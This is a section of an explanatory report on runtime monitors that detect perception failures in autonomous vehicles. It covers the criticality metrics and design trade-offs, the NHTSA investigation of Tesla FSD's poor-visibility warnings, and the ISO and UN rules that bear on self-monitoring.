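*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by the driving response they would require. It scores a false object by how much speed the vehicle would lose because of it, and a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. A third measure is the steering needed to avoid a collision. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The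 measures are meant for sorting recorded errors and do not replace full driving tests, but engineers could use them to train a monitor on the dangerous errors alone.

Sorting errors this way could make TRIM's figures even worse. If 80% of its correct alarms at 95% recall were for harmless misses, only about 174 of its 4,744 alarms, or 4%, would involve a real danger. The true share may be lower than 80%, since TRIM already ignores objects outside the corridor ahead.

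### The designs side by side

The table compares the main designs by false alarms, computing and upkeep. Consistency checks have their own row, although engineers can add them to any of the other designs.

| Design | False alarms | Computing | Work after retraining | Needs inner layers? | Most detailed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different monitor for each task | Add up if any alarm triggers the same response | Small for activation monitors, large for sampling | Refit the monitor of the retrained network | Depends on the method | Object or region |
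| One method, with a copy for each task | Add up in the same way | Same as above, once per task | Refit one copy, using the same procedure for every task | Depends on the method | Depends on whether the method scores frames, boxes or pixels |
| Shared backbone, with a monitor for each task | Add up, but probably overlap more | Small, because the monitors share features | Refit every monitor if the backbone changes | Yes | Task, and possibly region |
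| One input monitor for all tasks | One rate for the whole system, including alarms on unfamiliar but harmless scenes | One pass through a large encoder | None, unless the training images change | No | Whole frame |
| Modules that check one another | Include disagreements caused by poor alignment or timing | Small if the modules already run, large if engineers must add one | Recheck matching rules and assumed failure rates | No | Object, and the faulty module if enough others are correct |

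## What have road crashes and safety rules shown about self-monitoring?

Most evidence on monitors comes from recorded drives and simulators, because carmakers publish little about the monitors in the cars they sell. The best-documented public case is an investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It concerns software that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images.

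### How the Tesla investigation developed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system during that change.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla filed a report on it with NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

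NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a step it must take before it can seek a recall.

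| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| Estimated vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react appropriately to poor visibility | The degradation detection system does not detect the problem and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle totals count cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they have a known fault. The last row matters most for self-monitoring. NHTSA first asked broadly how FSD performs in poor visibility, but by 2026 it was concentrating on whether the software detects its own loss of performance.

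### Late alarms and missing vehicles

When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it reported in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. Again, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver early enough to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Monitors for missed objects are meant to catch this kind of silent failure.

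Tesla estimated that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, because a warning could come a second earlier and still leave the driver too little time. The estimate also implies that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six.

The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because the count leaves out cases where the software warned a driver in fog and the driver took over safely. It may also leave out some failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

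NHTSA says the available data "raise concerns" about the warning system, both before and after the update, but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect. When the engineering analysis began, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it still had to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

### What the regulator wants to know

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests, mostly questions, show what information an outside investigator needs to judge a monitor.

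Several of NHTSA's questions concern time. The agency asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. For each crash, it also asks for the interval between the last visibility alert and the impact.

When researchers score a monitor frame by frame, they often leave out the delay before the alarm and the driver's reaction time. In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) into glare that lasts 30 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm after 1.5 seconds and keeps it on until the glare ends, so it flags 95% of the bad frames. If the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to start braking, the car travels 120 metres through the glare before it begins to slow. Despite the monitor's 95% recall, its alarm comes too late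 for the driver to brake before reaching a vehicle stopped 100 metres into the glare.

NHTSA also asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of a component called Vision Failsafe, along with the threshold that triggers it. It also wants to know how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. With these figures, NHTSA could estimate how often the component fails, which it cannot do from the crash reports alone.

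Another request covers every FSD update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. Tesla must describe any trade-offs, including changes in the number of missed detections. The request does not prove that Tesla made its monitor less sensitive.

A correct alarm helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and what studies it did of the effect on drivers. Tests that score only the monitor's output would miss any harm from such a change, because the monitor would still flag the same frames.

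Drivers' expectations also matter. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks Tesla to explain 15 public statements and other examples of its publicity. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to watch for conditions the monitor might miss.

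### Tesla's answers

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA extended those to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These include requests for the list of crashes, the alerts and their thresholds, and the changes meant to reduce false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the requests for the detection logic and for Vision Failsafe's error counts.

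Much of what Tesla tells NHTSA may stay private. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response confidential. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation was still open after a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. If his account is right, the crash shows the weakness of any monitor that only alerts the driver. It is not evidence about the visibility warning. NHTSA does not appear to have made a decision on that warning public by early December 2026.

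### Why the case cannot settle the choice of design

The public documents do not establish how Vision Failsafe works. The names and questions in NHTSA's letter suggest a trained classifier that recognises poor visibility and triggers when its score crosses a threshold, but NHTSA also asks whether the software relies on confidence scores, sensor status or something else. If it is such a classifier, it resembles an input monitor, with one warning for everything that depends on the cameras.

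Even if Tesla does use one warning for all tasks, the crashes would not show that separate monitors are better. The warning could have failed because its training data contained too little glare, its threshold was too high, or the alert came too late. A separate monitor for the vehicle detector might have flagged the missed lead vehicle, or the same glare might have disabled it too.

The case is better evidence about how early a visibility warning has to come. It has to come before perception fails and leave enough time for the driver or the car to respond. FSD relies on the driver to respond, so its monitor has to react earlier than one that can start braking by itself.

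A second type of sensor might also have helped, since radar can often detect a vehicle that glare or dust hides from a camera. NHTSA has asked for all materials related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. No public evidence so far establishes that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

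By contrast, another NHTSA investigation of Tesla, into a feature for driving the car remotely, ended in April 2026 after Tesla updated the software (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). The updates were meant to improve detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation. Because Tesla changed several things together, the outcome does not show how much the changes to camera monitoring contributed.

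### What the ISO standards ask for

NHTSA is investigating an alleged defect rather than a breach of a rule about monitors. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) give carmakers more specific guidance, but neither is a law in itself.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part is broken. Glare is a typical example, because a camera can work as designed and still produce an image that doesn't show the car ahead. The standard gives manufacturers guidance on identifying such conditions, reducing the risk, testing the result and looking for new problems once the vehicles are in use.

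Manufacturers can reduce the risk by improving the sensors, restricting where the function operates or handing control to the driver. The last two usually require the vehicle to detect that it is reaching its limits, and a runtime monitor is one way to do that. ISO 21448 does not specify whether a vehicle should have one monitor or several.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI components in road vehicles, including what happens when one gives an inadequate output, such as an object list that omits a pedestrian. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard.) Manufacturers have to set safety requirements for the component and support them with an argument and evidence. The guidance includes architecture choices and measures during operation, so a monitor can form part of the argument, but the document does not prescribe a particular kind of monitor.

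### What the UN rules ask for

UN rules can be binding in the countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver remains on standby. It comes close to requiring the kind of monitor that NHTSA is investigating. The system must have strategies to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate for them, for example by refusing to switch on, returning control to the driver or slowing down.

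The same regulation says that a single perception malfunction should not cause a hazardous event, even when no part has failed. It leaves the design of the monitoring to the manufacturer, which describes its strategy for achieving this result and demonstrates that strategy's safety to the approval authorities' technical experts.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, apply to systems that perform the entire driving task, so they would not cover FSD while it depends on a supervising driver.

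The new rules require manufacturers to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers also need a safety management system. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the global technical regulation.

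The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment by collecting and reporting safety events over the vehicles' lifetime. This is separate from runtime monitoring, but the two can support each other, since engineers can use recorded failures to find errors that the runtime monitor missed. Tesla's difficulty in identifying relevant crashes shows how poor records can weaken that process.

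The performance requirements in the draft guidance relate most closely to runtime monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, they cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. A driverless vehicle can hardly respond to a failure it has not detected, so a manufacturer will probably need to include some form of self-monitoring in its safety case. An approach based on safety cases generally lets the manufacturer decide how to arrange the monitors.

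It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will judge that part of the case. The first workshop on applying the two regulations took place on 15 October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026) lists best practices, interpretations and proposed amendments among its subjects.

The choice of design would still affect what a manufacturer has to prove. With one input monitor, it would need evidence that the monitor's score gives timely warning of dangerous failures in every perception task. With separate monitors, it would need evidence that each one gives timely warning of dangerous failures in its own task and that their combined false alarms are acceptable.
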